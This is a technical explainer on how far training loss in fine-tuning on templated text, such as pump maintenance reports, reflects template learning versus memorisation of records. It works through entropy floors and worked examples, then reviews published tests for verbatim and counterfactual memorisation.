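# Templated text in fine-tuning: what low training loss shows about what a model has learned

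## Templates, training loss and the kinds of memorisation

Fine-tuning is the further training of a language model on a new and usually much smaller body of text, so that the model does better on some particular subject or task. The new text is often repetitive. Suppose a water company takes 5,000 entries from its maintenance database, one per pump, and turns each into a short report like this:

> Maintenance report: pump 4417 at Thornby station stopped on 3 May 2021 because of a worn seal. The duty engineer isolated the pump, logged the fault and informed the shift supervisor.

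Only the pump number, the station, the date and the cause change from one report to the next. The company fine-tunes an open model on the 5,000 reports in three passes. Within minutes the training loss, a running measure of how badly the model predicts the text, drops from 2.4 to 0.6. The company can't conclude from this drop alone that the model now knows its pumps, because the curve might look much the same if the model had learned the sentence pattern but nothing about any particular pump.

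### What the loss measures

A language model handles text as a string of tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary as the possible next one. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, describe how training works from there. At each position the training program looks up the probability that the model gave to the token that really comes next, and takes the negative logarithm of it. Then it moves on one position and gives the model the true text to continue from, whatever the model had predicted. The loss is the average over all positions:

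$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

Here $T$ is the number of tokens that count towards the loss, $x_t$ is the token at position $t$, $x_{<t}$ is everything before it, and $p_\theta$ is the probability under a model with weights $\theta$, the adjustable numbers inside the network. The loss $L$ is called cross-entropy. The general formula has a term for every token in the vocabulary at each position, but only the term for the true next token remains, because its target probability is one and all the others are zero. Training adjusts the weights in small steps to lower $L$.

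Loss calculated with natural logarithms is measured in nats. A token the model was certain of adds nothing to the sum, a token with probability one half adds 0.69 nats, and a token with probability one in a thousand adds 6.9. Dividing nats by 0.693 (the natural logarithm of 2) gives bits. Raising $e$ to the power of the average loss gives perplexity, as defined in *Perplexity of fixed-length models* by Hugging Face, a company that publishes widely used open-source software for training language models. The water company's starting loss of 2.4 nats is about 3.5 bits per token, or a perplexity of 11, as if the model were choosing among eleven equally likely tokens each time. Its final loss of 0.6 nats is about 0.87 bits, or a perplexity of 1.8. The fall is three quarters in nats and in bits but more than four fifths in perplexity, so a percentage is ambiguous without the unit.

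Jurafsky and Martin warn that perplexity depends on the number of tokens in the text, so it is hard to compare two models on it if they use different tokenisers, the programs that cut text into tokens. The same is true of loss per token. The problem does not arise within a single run.

A second problem is that losses from different runs may be averaged over different kinds of tokens. According to Hugging Face's *SFT Trainer*, the manual for a common fine-tuning program, the logged loss is an average over the tokens that the program has not masked out. For plain text, that means everything except padding. For pairs of prompt and completion, the program counts only the completion by default. For conversations, it counts only the assistant's replies if the user turns that option on. Two runs that both end at a loss of 0.6 may therefore have been measured on different parts of their data. The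 program also logs how often the model's top guess is the right token, but that figure is averaged over the same tokens and so has the same problem.

### Epochs, held-out loss and LoRA

An epoch is one pass through the whole training set. During the first epoch, the program computes the loss on each batch of reports before the model trains on that batch, so an early fall in loss must come from something the reports have in common, unless some are duplicates. From the second epoch on, the loss may fall partly because the model has already trained on the same reports.

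For this reason practitioners usually keep some texts out of training and compute the same average on them. This average is called the held-out loss, or validation loss, and the rule for choosing those texts is called the split. It protects against some mistakes, but the split matters a great deal. If the water company sets aside 500 reports at random, they will still mention the duty engineer and the shift supervisor in exactly the same words as the other 4,500. The held-out loss would fall sharply even for a model that had learned little besides the wording.

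Jurafsky and Martin use "fine-tuning" for extra training that adapts some or all of a model's weights. In a run like the water company's, the usual economy is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, which leaves the original weights alone. Schulman (2025), in *LoRA Without Regret*, gives the formula: LoRA replaces each weight matrix $W$ that it adapts with

$$W' = W + \gamma BA$$

where $\gamma$ is a constant and training changes only $A$ and $B$, two thin matrices with far fewer entries than $W$. If $W$ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns it holds about 16.8 million numbers. With a rank of 16, meaning that $B$ is 16 columns wide and $A$ is 16 rows deep, the two together hold 131,072. The reasoning behind this is that a fine-tuning set contains little information compared with the model, and it seems wasteful to rewrite the whole model to absorb it. It would be wrong to infer that an adapter (the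 trained pair $A$ and $B$) is too small to store individual records. In Schulman's judgement LoRA has enough capacity to hold the essential information in fine-tuning sets of the usual size, and 5,000 pump reports are a small set.

### Where templated text comes from

A template is fixed wording with gaps, from which someone makes many training texts by filling the gaps. The gaps are slots, and one filled-in text is a record. The water company's template has four slots, in capitals here:

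> Maintenance report: pump NUMBER at STATION station stopped on DATE because of CAUSE. The duty engineer isolated the pump, logged the fault and informed the shift supervisor.

Databases and forms produce text like this naturally, since a report, an invoice or a property listing is often a row of a table with words around it. Researchers also produce it on purpose, because templates let them control how often each fact appears in the training data. *How to inject knowledge efficiently?* (2025) starts from facts in the form of triples (a subject, a relation and an object), puts every triple through ten templates written for its topic and repeats each result ten times, which makes 100 training texts per fact. A variant uses 100 templates per topic, each once per fact, which gives the same number of texts with ten times as many wordings. When a dataset's description gives only the number of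 records, it is easy to miss the difference between repeating a fact and repeating a sentence.

Other templates are unplanned. To fine-tune a model on conversations, a program first turns each list of messages into one string of tokens, putting control markers around each message to show who is speaking. Hugging Face's *Chat templates* describes two chat models that use different markers even though they share a base model, Mistral-7B. The company's fine-tuning program applies this formatting automatically to conversational data. So even a set of conversations in which no two messages are alike has a template, and the markers count towards the loss unless the user masks them.

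Fixed instructions are the remaining common source of templated text. Jurafsky and Martin print a prompt for judging the sentiment of a review. It contains a slot for the review, a fixed question, the two permitted answers (P for positive, N for negative) and the opening words of the reply, leaving only the letter to fill in. A team that fine-tuned a model on thousands of these and scored every token would average the loss over a great deal of constant text. If the team scored the letter alone, a model that had learned only that the answer was P or N, and gave each a probability of one half, would have a loss of 0.69 nats. A loss of 0.6, which was impressive for the water company, would be only slightly better than that.

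### Three things a lower loss can reflect

The simplest possibility is template learning, in which the model predicts the fixed wording and the kinds of value that fill the slots, without storing particular records. Given the report on pump 4417 as far as "because of", such a model will produce a cause of the right kind. It may produce "a worn seal" if worn seals are common, but it would be just as likely to do so for another pump. It will then produce the sentence about the duty engineer without a mistake.

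*FictionalQA* (Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues, 2025) describes something close to this, called stylistic memorisation, in which a model's text resembles a training text in its formatting and phrasing but differs in content. *Detection and Measurement of Syntactic Templates in Generated Text* (2024) uses a stricter definition, under which the model must reproduce the same sequence of parts of speech, whatever the words. One of its samples is a sentence from the open model OLMo-7B giving the average industrial rent per square foot in a place called Peterson. The sentence reads like a property listing, and a reader could easily take it for a remembered fact, but the caption explains that in such samples the model swaps in synonyms or different numbers.

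Verbatim memorisation is the ability to reproduce the exact text of a particular training record. For example, given "Maintenance report: pump 4417 at Thornby station stopped on", the model continues "3 May 2021 because of a worn seal". There are thousands of possible dates, so a lucky guess is unlikely. Kirchenbauer and colleagues test for verbatim memorisation by splitting a training text in two and checking whether the model can generate the second part from the first. *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (Xiong, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) lists definitions based on exact matches and near matches, as well as a counterfactual definition that compares models trained with and without the text.

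With templated data, though, an exact match can be misleading. Prashanth, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect*, divide exact reproduction into recitation of text that occurs many times in the training data, reconstruction of text that follows a predictable pattern, and recollection of text that is neither. They point out that a model can reconstruct a sequence perfectly even if the sequence was never in its training data. By their narrow working rules, a passage that occurs six or more times is a candidate for recitation, and only repeating or counting patterns qualify for reconstruction. The duty engineer's sentence occurs 5,000 times, so it belongs under recitation. Either way, reproducing that sentence at the end of the report on pump 4417 doesn't show that the model remembers anything about pump 4417, because it would end a report on a nonexistent pump with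 the same sentence. In a templated dataset, evidence of verbatim memorisation has to come from slots whose contents can't be inferred from the surrounding text.

The company hoped the model would gain usable knowledge, a fact or rule that it can apply in wordings and tasks that differ from the training text. For example, the model could answer the question "What put pump 4417 out of action in the spring of 2021?" by saying that a seal had worn out, or it could include pump 4417 in a list of pumps whose seals need checking. Kirchenbauer and colleagues call this factual memorisation, and test for it with questions about facts that the model was trained on only in documents.

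A fact can be written as a triple of subject, relation and object, which separates it from any one way of stating it. *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge* (2025) gives the example (Painblanc, located in, France). For each fact, the researchers write 21 openings that state the subject and relation in different ways, have the model complete each one ten times, and record the share of the 210 completions that contain the right object. A high score would mean that the model's recall of the fact does not depend on one phrasing. It would be weaker evidence about other tasks, because all 21 openings supply the subject and leave the object for the model to fill in.

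Rules raise the same issue. Suppose that every pump whose number begins with 44 is at Thornby. A model could learn this from the reports and correctly write "Thornby" in a report on pump 4482, which was not in the training set, so it would be doing more than copying. But the same model might fail when someone asks in plain words where pump 4482 is. In that case, the rule works only inside the template and hardly counts as usable knowledge.

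Researchers use "memorisation" to mean different things. For Kirchenbauer and colleagues, memorising a fact is almost always desirable and includes being able to use it elsewhere. *The Files are in the Computer* (Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2024), which is about copyright, uses the word only when someone can reconstruct from the model a near-exact copy of a substantial portion of a specific piece of training data. It insists that not all learning is memorisation. Saying that a model "has memorised its training data" could therefore be praise or a warning that the data could leak.

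All three can also happen together in one run, and the formula for the loss has no term that separates them. Template learning raises the probability of the fixed words and narrows the guesses for each slot, and the amount by which this can lower the loss can be calculated. Any further fall comes from getting particular slot values right. A model that can only recite the report on pump 4417 and a model that can also answer questions about the pump may give "worn seal" the same high probability in the same place, in which case their losses on that record would be identical.

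### Outputs and internal representations

The evidence so far has come from a model's outputs. Activations are the numbers a model computes between input and output. They change with each text the model reads, while the weights, as Jurafsky and Martin note, stay the same from one prompt to the next. An internal representation is a pattern of activations that encodes some piece of information. When the model has read "pump 4417", its activations might already encode that the pump is at Thornby, or only that a station name is due in a few words' time. Investigators can look for the difference with a probe, a small classifier trained to read a piece of information, such as the station, from the activations.

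Whether a model's internals matter depends on what the model is for. Cooper and Grimmelmann distinguish memorisation, which is a property of the trained model, from regurgitation, which happens when the copied text appears in an output. A model may hold text that no prompt has yet brought out, so they argue that a technical account has to include the model's internals. Their argument is about what the weights contain, and an investigator can see some of that content being used by looking at the activations. A company that plans to release weights fine-tuned on templates with customers' names in the slots has good reason to worry about what those weights contain. So does anyone who plans to use a model on inputs unlike those they have tested, since two models whose outputs have matched so far may differ on the next input. A company that only wants new pump reports in the house style can probably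 judge the model by its reports.

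## How much of a fall in loss the template explains

Anyone who has the template and recovers the loss on each token can work out how much of the fall in loss comes from learning the template, and how much must come from memorizing records or learning some regularity among the slots. The loss curve alone doesn't show this split.

### Splitting the loss by token

The first step is to label every scored token as fixed or slot. This is easy for text that a script made from a template, because the script can record where it put each value. However, the tokeniser may merge the end of a value with the punctuation after it, so that a year and a full stop become a single token. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained small models on invented biographies and avoided this problem by tokenising the templates before inserting the values. Someone whose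 run is already over can count a merged token as a slot token, since nearly all of its uncertainty comes from the value.

Next, run the original model and the fine-tuned model over the same training records, without updating either, and average the loss on each group. The losses in the log won't do for this, because the weights kept changing while the program computed them. If a record has $n_f$ fixed tokens with mean loss $L_f$ and $n_s$ slot tokens with mean loss $L_s$, the overall mean is

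$$L = \frac{n_f L_f + n_s L_s}{n_f + n_s}$$

Most templates have many more fixed tokens than slot tokens, so $L$ mostly follows $L_f$.

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, warn against judging what a model has stored by its average loss per word. Their example is a biography in which a woman "received mentorship and guidance from faculty members" at a university, where only the university's name is worth knowing. They add up the loss over the tokens of that value, the name, and ignore the rest. A sum is better than an average here because some tokens of a value are harder to predict than others. After "Massachusetts Institute of", a model needs no information about the woman to predict "Technology". The sum is the negative log-probability of the whole value, and it doesn't depend on how many tokens the value is split into.

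### The entropy floor

No model can remove all of the slot loss on records it has never trained on. If a field takes one of 1,000 values with equal probability, and nothing earlier in the text gives a clue, the best a model can do is to give each value a probability of one in a thousand. That costs $\ln 1000 = 6.91$ nats, which is the entropy of the field. Where some values are commoner than others the entropy is lower:

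$$H = -\sum_v p(v)\ln p(v)$$

If worn seals caused 70% of the water company's stoppages and three other causes accounted for 10% each, the cause field would have an entropy of 0.94 nats. The entropy would be 1.39 nats if all four causes were equally common.

Adding up the fields and dividing by the number of scored tokens $T$ gives the entropy floor, the lowest average loss that any model can reach on fresh records:

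$$L_{\text{floor}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_j H(V_j \mid V_1,\dots,V_{j-1})$$

The term inside the sum is the uncertainty left in field $j$ once the model has read the fields before it. If Thornby has old pumps and a neighbouring station has new ones, the station helps predict the cause, so the cause field adds a little less to the floor than it would alone. A value that appears twice in a record counts only once, because the model can copy it the second time. The fixed words add nothing if there is only one template. With ten templates picked at random, the choice adds $\ln 10 = 2.3$ nats per record, most of it on the first word where the templates differ.

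People who estimate the floor from their own table can easily set it too low. Suppose a field such as a serial number has 100,000 equally likely values, and the table has 5,000 rows. The field's true entropy is 11.5 nats, but nearly every value in the table occurs just once, so the observed frequencies give about 8.5. A floor that is too low makes the model seem to have stored less than it has. Estimating entropy from how the values are generated (for example, as a five-digit number or a choice from a list of 40 stations) is safer than using counts of rare values.

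Zucchet and colleagues use the same idea under the name "no knowledge baseline". Each of their invented people has six attributes, including a birthplace from a list of 800 cities and a degree subject from a list of 100, and the baseline is about 6.8 nats per attribute. Their models' loss on the attributes reached this baseline very early in training, stayed there for a while, and fell further only as the models began to connect particular people with particular values. The flat stretch lasted longer when the data included more people, almost in proportion to their number. So a model whose loss has flattened may have learned the template and the value pools but stored no records yet, and may start storing them if training continues. These models started from random weights, and Zucchet and colleagues trace the flat stretch to the time the network takes to build its machinery for recall. A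 pretrained model has presumably built much of that already, so the flat stretch may be short or missing in a fine-tune.

### A worked example

In an invented dataset, each prompt gives a record's reference number and the record follows. The loss is computed only on the record, which has 50 fixed tokens and 10 slot tokens. The slot tokens form five independent two-token fields, each uniform over 1,000 values, so the five fields together have an entropy of 34.5 nats.

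Before fine-tuning, the fixed tokens cost 2.0 nats each and the slot tokens 4.0. The table shows the losses at three points.

| What the model has learned | Fixed tokens, nats each | Slot tokens, nats each | Mean loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 2.00 | 4.00 | 2.33 |
| The wording and the value pools | 0.02 | 3.45 | 0.59 |
| The wording and every training record | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.03 |

In the middle row the loss has fallen by 75%, but the model has not stored any records. It gives every slot value a probability of one in a thousand, whether or not the record is in the training set. The entropy floor is $34.5/60 = 0.58$ nats per token, and the other 0.01 comes from the 0.02 nats left on each fixed token. Nearly all of the fall comes from learning the wording. Of the 104-nat drop per record, 99 nats came from the fixed tokens and only about 5 from learning the value pools. The water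 company's curve, which fell from 2.4 to 0.6, looks much like this one.

The bottom row is quite different. A mean of 0.03 is far below the floor, and no model could reach it without information about these particular records. Allen-Zhu and Li give a formula that turns the loss into an amount of information. If the fields of a record can take $S$ different combinations of values, all equally likely, and the summed loss on the values is $\ell$ nats, the model has stored

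$$\log_2\frac{S}{e^{\ell}}$$

bits about it. Here $S$ is $1000^5$ and $\ell$ is 1.0, which gives 48 bits per record out of a possible 50. Their own templated biographies hold 47.6 bits per person, apart from the name, so the invented record is of a realistic size.

The reference number in the prompt matters because without it, a model that had stored every record perfectly would still have to guess which one was coming next. Allen-Zhu and Li show this for names. With $N$ people in the data, even a perfect model has a loss of $\ln N$ on the name. The water company's reports begin with the pump number, and if the program scores it, a model that can recite all 5,000 reports still has a loss of about 8.5 nats on it every time. A high loss on that slot is therefore not evidence against storage, and the slots to check are the later ones.

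These numbers also support Schulman's view that a small adapter can store a dataset of this size. At 48 bits each, 5,000 records come to about 240,000 bits. Allen-Zhu and Li found that models stored about 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and about 1 bit when it appeared 100 times. At those rates the records need between 120,000 and 240,000 parameters, and a rank-16 adapter on two matrices of 4,096 by 4,096 would have enough. The rates are only a rough guide to LoRA, because they come from models that started from random weights. With only three passes over the data, an adapter is more likely to be limited by too few exposures than by too few parameters.

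The percentage fall depends heavily on the starting loss. The example's two nats per fixed token is an invented figure, and standard wording often starts with a much lower loss. *SoFT* (2026) reports that, in one set of terminal-agent transcripts, the base model already gave 87% of tokens a probability above 0.9, which is a loss of less than 0.11 nats each. If the fixed tokens in the example had started at 0.1 nats, the mean would have fallen from 0.75 to 0.59, or 21% instead of 75%, though in both cases the model would have learned nothing about the records.

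When the mean slot loss falls between the middle and bottom rows, it doesn't show how the loss is spread across records. A mean of 1.78 nats could come from a model that has half-learned every record, or from one that has stored half the records, at 0.10 nats per slot token, and left the other half at 3.45. The difference matters to anyone worried about customers' details leaking. *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (2026) gives some reason to expect the second case. In one of its synthetic tasks, where each example has a single correct answer token, the loss on an individual token typically stays near the level of guessing, drops within a fairly narrow window of training and then stays low. The average over many such tokens can still fall smoothly. It is worth plotting the slot losses record by record before interpreting their mean.

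### When one field determines another

In a variant of this example, the fourth field determines the fifth, as a part number might determine its supplier code. The records look the same as before, and each field on its own is still uniform over 1,000 values, but a model that has learned the rule can predict the fifth field from the fourth. This lowers its loss by 6.91 nats per record, or 0.12 nats per token. A model that has learned the wording, the value pools and the rule has a mean loss of 0.48 nats per token instead of 0.59.

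This is about 6% of the total fall in loss from 2.33. The fixed sentences, which nobody needed a model to learn, account for more than fourteen times as much. The rule may be the most useful thing in the dataset, but someone watching the loss curve would probably not notice when the model learned it.

The calculated floor will also be too high if the analyst misses a rule linking the fields. An analyst who believed the five fields to be independent would put the floor at 0.58, see a training loss of 0.48, and conclude that the model had stored some 8 to 10 bits about each record, when it had stored none. Zucchet and colleagues can say that any model below their baseline has learned something about particular people, because they built their data so that no fact follows from another. Fields in real tables are rarely independent. For example, postcodes go with towns and prices go with products.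 A loss slightly below the calculated floor may therefore only mean that the analyst missed a dependence, though this is a much less plausible explanation for a loss near zero on every field.

You also can't tell from training loss whether a model that has memorized the records has learned the rule. Suppose two models can both recite every training record, and one has also learned the rule. Both have a loss of 0.1 nats per token on the fifth field and a mean loss of 0.03. The first model predicts the field from memory alone, while the second may use memory, the rule or both. Learning the rule can't lower the loss much further because it is already close to zero, and for the same reason further training does little to move the first model towards learning it.

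On fresh records, the model with the rule can reach a loss of about 0.48, while the model without it can do no better than 0.59. It will probably do worse than that, because Zucchet and colleagues found that as soon as their models began to store facts about people in the training data, they began to make confident wrong predictions about people outside it.

### When the template or the values are unknown

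Some text is repetitive even though it wasn't written from a template. Support agents reuse phrases, and so do language models that write training data, but there is no list of the fixed tokens. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Reasoning Tokens and Boilerplate Tokens For Language Model Fine-tuning*, devised a test for this situation, using examples of models calling software tools. They shuffled 1% of the data so that responses no longer matched the requests before them, then fine-tuned a copy of the model on the result. The copy could learn phrases that recur across responses, but nothing that depends on the request. They then compared the copy's loss with the original model's on each token of the real data. They classed a token as boilerplate if the copy's loss was lower, and otherwise as specific to the example.

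On tokens that are easy to classify, such as brackets and field labels, the test was wrong 0.82% of the time in one dataset and 2.62% in the other. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that even experts would struggle to label the tokens in a phrase like "should call" consistently, and they expect the method to fail where the boilerplate varies a lot. They wanted the labels so they could give example-specific tokens more weight in training, but the same labels can be used to plot separate loss curves for boilerplate and example-specific tokens.

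The test needs to change for strict templates. In the worked example, a copy trained on mismatched reference numbers and records would still learn the value pools, so its loss on slot tokens would fall from 4.0 towards 3.45. A test based only on whether the loss fell would class all the slot tokens as boilerplate. The size of the remaining loss is a better guide for these templates, since 0.02 and 3.45 are easy to tell apart.

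A different difficulty arises when the template is plain enough but nobody can write down how likely the slot values are. Free-text fields are the usual culprit. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, replace the entropy with the loss of a reference model, one that approximates the true distribution of the data. Their measure of how much a model has memorised about a text $x$ comes to

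$$\log_2\frac{\max\{p_{\text{model}}(x),\,p_{\text{ref}}(x)\}}{p_{\text{ref}}(x)}$$

This is the number of bits that the trained model saves in encoding the text, beyond what the reference model already saves. The score uses the larger of the two probabilities, so it is never negative, and a text that the trained model predicts badly can't cancel out one that it has stored. For strings of random tokens, Morris and colleagues used the known true distribution as the reference, which makes the calculation the same as comparing the loss with the entropy. For ordinary text, they used a larger model trained on much more data.

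A second copy of the same base model, fine-tuned on different reports from the same template, would be a better reference for pump reports than a large general model. The general model has not been trained on the company's template, so it would assign a low probability to the duty engineer's sentence. The second copy would have learned the wording, the value pools and perhaps the rules, but none of the records in question. Making it requires a second training run.

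### Lower loss with worse results

When people compare runs on different datasets, rather than stages of one run, the share of easy tokens can badly mislead them. Li, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy*, found a case in which the dataset that gave the lower training loss consistently produced the worse model.

Li and colleagues gathered roughly 500,000 hard mathematics problems from public collections. Each problem was solved by DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, two open models that write out long reasoning before they answer. Li and colleagues kept only solutions whose final answer passed an automatic check, so the two training sets, one from each model, covered the same problems and contained correct answers. They fine-tuned four base models on each set, with the same settings and almost the same number of steps.

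The training loss settled at about 0.2 to 0.3 on the DeepSeek-R1 solutions and stayed at around 0.6 on the gpt-oss solutions. The table gives the average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks after fine-tuning.

| Base model | Trained on DeepSeek-R1 solutions | Trained on gpt-oss solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.5% | 54.6% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 71.5% | 76.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29.5% | 50.5% |
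| Qwen3-8B | 57.4% | 62.7% |

The gap is 21 points for Llama-3.1-8B and close to 5 points for the other models. Most of it comes from the harder benchmarks. On MATH500, the easiest of the five, the three Qwen models scored about the same whichever solutions they had trained on.

The gap remained after Li and colleagues tested two possible explanations. To check whether the DeepSeek-R1 solutions needed more training, they varied the length of the runs from 1,500 to 4,500 steps for two of the base models, until accuracy stopped improving. To check whether the students of DeepSeek-R1, which write longer answers, were running out of tokens during the tests, they raised the limit from 32,000 to 96,000 tokens for the three models that allowed it.

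Li and colleagues then looked at the loss token by token. After training, about three quarters of the tokens in the DeepSeek-R1 solutions had a loss below 0.1. Many of these are routine, like the digits in a simple sum. The high-loss tokens tend to be words where the reasoning turns: "Perhaps" and "Another" in the DeepSeek-R1 solutions, "Thus" and "yields" in the gpt-oss ones. On a selection of these words, the average loss fell from 3.54 to 1.53 for DeepSeek-R1 and from 4.08 to 1.78 for gpt-oss. So the two datasets ended up fairly close on these words, while their overall averages differed by a factor of two or three. Li and colleagues call this a dilution effect, because the DeepSeek-R1 solutions contain a larger proportion of routine tokens, which lower the average. Some of the closeness comes from the method, since they picked the words from among the high-loss tokens of each dataset.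 But the larger share of near-zero tokens in the DeepSeek-R1 solutions also appears in the full distribution of losses, which doesn't depend on that choice.

Dilution explains why the loss was lower but not why the models were worse, so Li and colleagues examined the structure of the solutions. They had another model label the reasoning steps in 100 solutions from each source. In the DeepSeek-R1 solutions, 33.3% of steps introduced a new idea and 62.0% continued an existing one, compared with 22.5% and 74.6% in the gpt-oss solutions. DeepSeek-R1 was also more likely to follow one new idea with another without working through either. The Qwen3-8B model trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions learned the same pattern and repeated it on the test problems.

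Two further experiments support this account. In one, Li and colleagues deleted a random 10% of the steps from every solution and trained again. This hurt the models that learned from gpt-oss much more than those that learned from DeepSeek-R1, and a few of the latter even improved, as one would expect if many DeepSeek-R1 steps led nowhere. In the other, they removed the DeepSeek-R1 solutions that branched most often, measured by the number of steps containing words such as "Perhaps" and "Alternatively". Qwen3-8B's score rose from 57.4% to 59.6% when it trained on the half with the fewest such steps, and fell to 56.2% on the half with the most. Length does not explain the gain, because removing the longest fifth of the solutions lowered the same model's score to 54.5%. The filtering experiment is stronger evidence, since both halves had the same number of solutions. Even so, the best filtered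 set left Qwen3-8B three points short of the 62.7% it reached with gpt-oss solutions, so branching probably explains only part of the difference.

The pattern also does not appear everywhere. Shmidman, Fredman and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason*, compared the same two teachers on 242,000 problems, using two base models of 12 billion parameters each, and found that both teachers led to similar accuracy. Their test was more lenient, since it counted a problem as solved if any of eight attempts succeeded. The largest difference, 30.0% for gpt-oss against 23.3% for DeepSeek-R1, was two problems on a benchmark of 30. They also found that one base model's loss on DeepSeek-R1 solutions started very low and hardly moved, which they attribute to its earlier training on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. Such training could also have lowered some of the losses that Li and colleagues measured, though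 hardly those for Llama-3.1-8B, which was released before DeepSeek-R1.

A lower loss does sometimes indicate a better teacher. *From Weeks to Hours* (2026) reports that a student learned best from the teachers whose rewordings of the problems had the lowest average loss under the student before any fine-tuning. The teachers all reworded the same problems, and the loss covered only the rewording, so a low loss suggests that the teacher's phrasing is already familiar to the student. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, the losses instead came from training on whole solutions, and the proportion of routine text differed between sets.

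Mathematical reasoning is not strictly templated text. It has no fixed list of slots, nobody can calculate its entropy floor, and nothing in a pump report corresponds to a habit of abandoning ideas half-way. The experiment therefore gives no reason to think that a templated dataset with a low loss will make a model worse at anything. But predictable tokens dilute the mean loss in templated text too. Adding a standard 60-token disclaimer to every record in the worked example lowers the mean loss at the floor from 0.59 to 0.31 once the model has learned the disclaimer, although the model has learned nothing more about any record. That drop is about the size of the gap between the two sets of solutions. *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) accordingly tests loss as a ranking only among runs that share a model and a dataset. A company choosing between two templates for the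 same records can avoid this problem by comparing the summed loss on the slot values, which stays at 34.5 nats with or without the disclaimer.

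## Measuring whether training records have been copied

Most published tests for copying check a model's output. Researchers designed them for books, web pages and code, where a long exact match is unlikely to happen by chance. On templated text, the same tests can report copying where there is none and miss copying that has begun.

### Prompting with the start of a record

The usual test gives the model the start of a training record and checks whether it continues with exactly the words that follow in the record. In *Early Detection and Reduction of Memorisation for Domain Adaptation and Instruction Tuning*, Slack and Al Moubayed (2025) count a text as memorised if the model reproduces the next 20 tokens after a prefix of 12, 16 or 20 tokens. The model decodes greedily, always picking the most likely next token. They avoid prefixes shorter than 12 tokens because those recur in too many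 places.

This test would give misleading results on the pump reports. With each word and punctuation mark counted as one token, the last 20 tokens of the report on pump 4417 are "a worn seal." and the sentence about the duty engineer. If worn seals caused 70% of the stoppages, a model that has learned only the template will write "a worn seal" for every pump and so complete 70% of the reports exactly, whether or not it trained on them.

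The test can also miss information that the model has only partly learned. Suppose training has raised the probability of the right cause for one pump from 10% to 40%, but "a worn seal" still has a probability of 50%. The model has stored something about that pump, but the test doesn't detect it because greedy decoding still gives the wrong cause.

Real models can also complete text they were not trained on. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, trained models of up to 2.8 billion parameters and collected the 50-token passages that each model could finish from the first 25 tokens. They then deleted every exact copy of those passages from the training data and trained again from scratch. The new models still completed about 40% of the deleted passages. When a stricter filter also removed text that shared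 shorter runs of tokens with the passages, the figure fell to about 1%. The passages that models could still complete followed a predictable pattern such as counting, overlapped with the training data in short pieces, or had near-duplicates in it, as almost every record in a templated dataset does.

Morris and colleagues measured how often models could complete passages of web text from the training set and from a separate test set, after removing all duplicates. As the training set grew, the completion rate on training passages fell until it almost exactly matched the rate on test passages. At that point, the model could have made every successful completion without having trained on the passage. A completion rate on training records therefore means little without the rate on unseen records from the same source.

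### Overlap scores

Slack and Al Moubayed also use a score that gives credit for partial matches. They list the runs of four, five and six consecutive tokens (n-grams) in the true continuation, and calculate the percentage that also appear in the model's output, in any order. Suppose pump 2230 really stopped because of "a blown fuse" and the model writes "a worn seal". The only informative words are wrong, but 39 of the 48 runs match, so the score is 81 out of 100. If all the causes have this form, a model that has learned only the template will average about 94 over the whole dataset.

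*TildeOpen LLM* (2026) reports a case in which a model reproduced boilerplate such as HTML headers word for word, while the rest of its text covered a different topic from the original.

The developers of Apertus, a pair of open models with 8 and 70 billion parameters released in 2025, tested whether the models had memorized training text. They put passages from Project Gutenberg books into the training data between 1 and 128 times each, and trained with a loss that skips some tokens to discourage copying. They then gave the models the start of each passage and compared the models' next 500 tokens with the original using Rouge-L, which is the length of the longest series of tokens that appears in the same order in both texts, divided by the original's length. The average score was about 0.18, hardly different from the score on passages the models had never trained on.

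Some passages scored much higher, and many of these were tables, recipe lists and contents pages, which use few distinct tokens. The developers found that high scores typically went with no more than 200 distinct tokens among the 500, a ratio of 0.4 or less, and they interpreted these scores as template learning rather than verbatim memorisation. The correlation between this ratio and the overlap score was −0.54 for passages inserted in the first stage of training and −0.45 for those inserted later.

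This is sensible as a first filter, but the correlations are moderate. Squaring them shows that the ratio accounts for only 29% and 20% of the variation in overlap. A low ratio also can't show whether a model guessed a table's layout or remembered its numbers.

The ratio is also hard to use on pump reports because it detects repetition within a passage, not between records. The report on pump 4417 has 35 tokens, of which 31 are distinct, so its ratio is 0.89. Short texts have high ratios, and the threshold of 0.4 is meant for 500 tokens. Fourteen reports placed end to end make 490 tokens, and their ratio can't be above about 0.25. Anyone using this filter on short records should join them first.

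### Comparison with a model that never saw the record

A fairer test compares the model with another that had the same training except for the record in question. *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (2021) turns this into a definition:

$$\text{mem}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{S \ni x}\big[M(A(S),x)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{S' \not\ni x}\big[M(A(S'),x)\big]$$

$S$ is a random subset of the training data that includes the record $x$, and $S'$ is one that excludes it. $A$ is the training procedure, and $M$ measures how well the resulting model does on $x$, for example by its accuracy in predicting each token. The first term is the average performance of models trained on the record, and the second is the average for models trained without it. The same set of models can be used to test every record. If an investigator trains twenty models, each on a random half of the data, about ten of them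 will have trained on any given record.

The duty engineer's sentence would score close to zero on this measure, because models learn it equally well from other reports. The date pump 4417 stopped could score highly. *Undesirable Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024) describes an experiment with 400 models in which the texts with high scores were generally unconventional, such as text in capitals, multilingual text, tables and bullet lists. So the kinds of text that the Apertus developers treated as false alarms can include records that a model has memorised.

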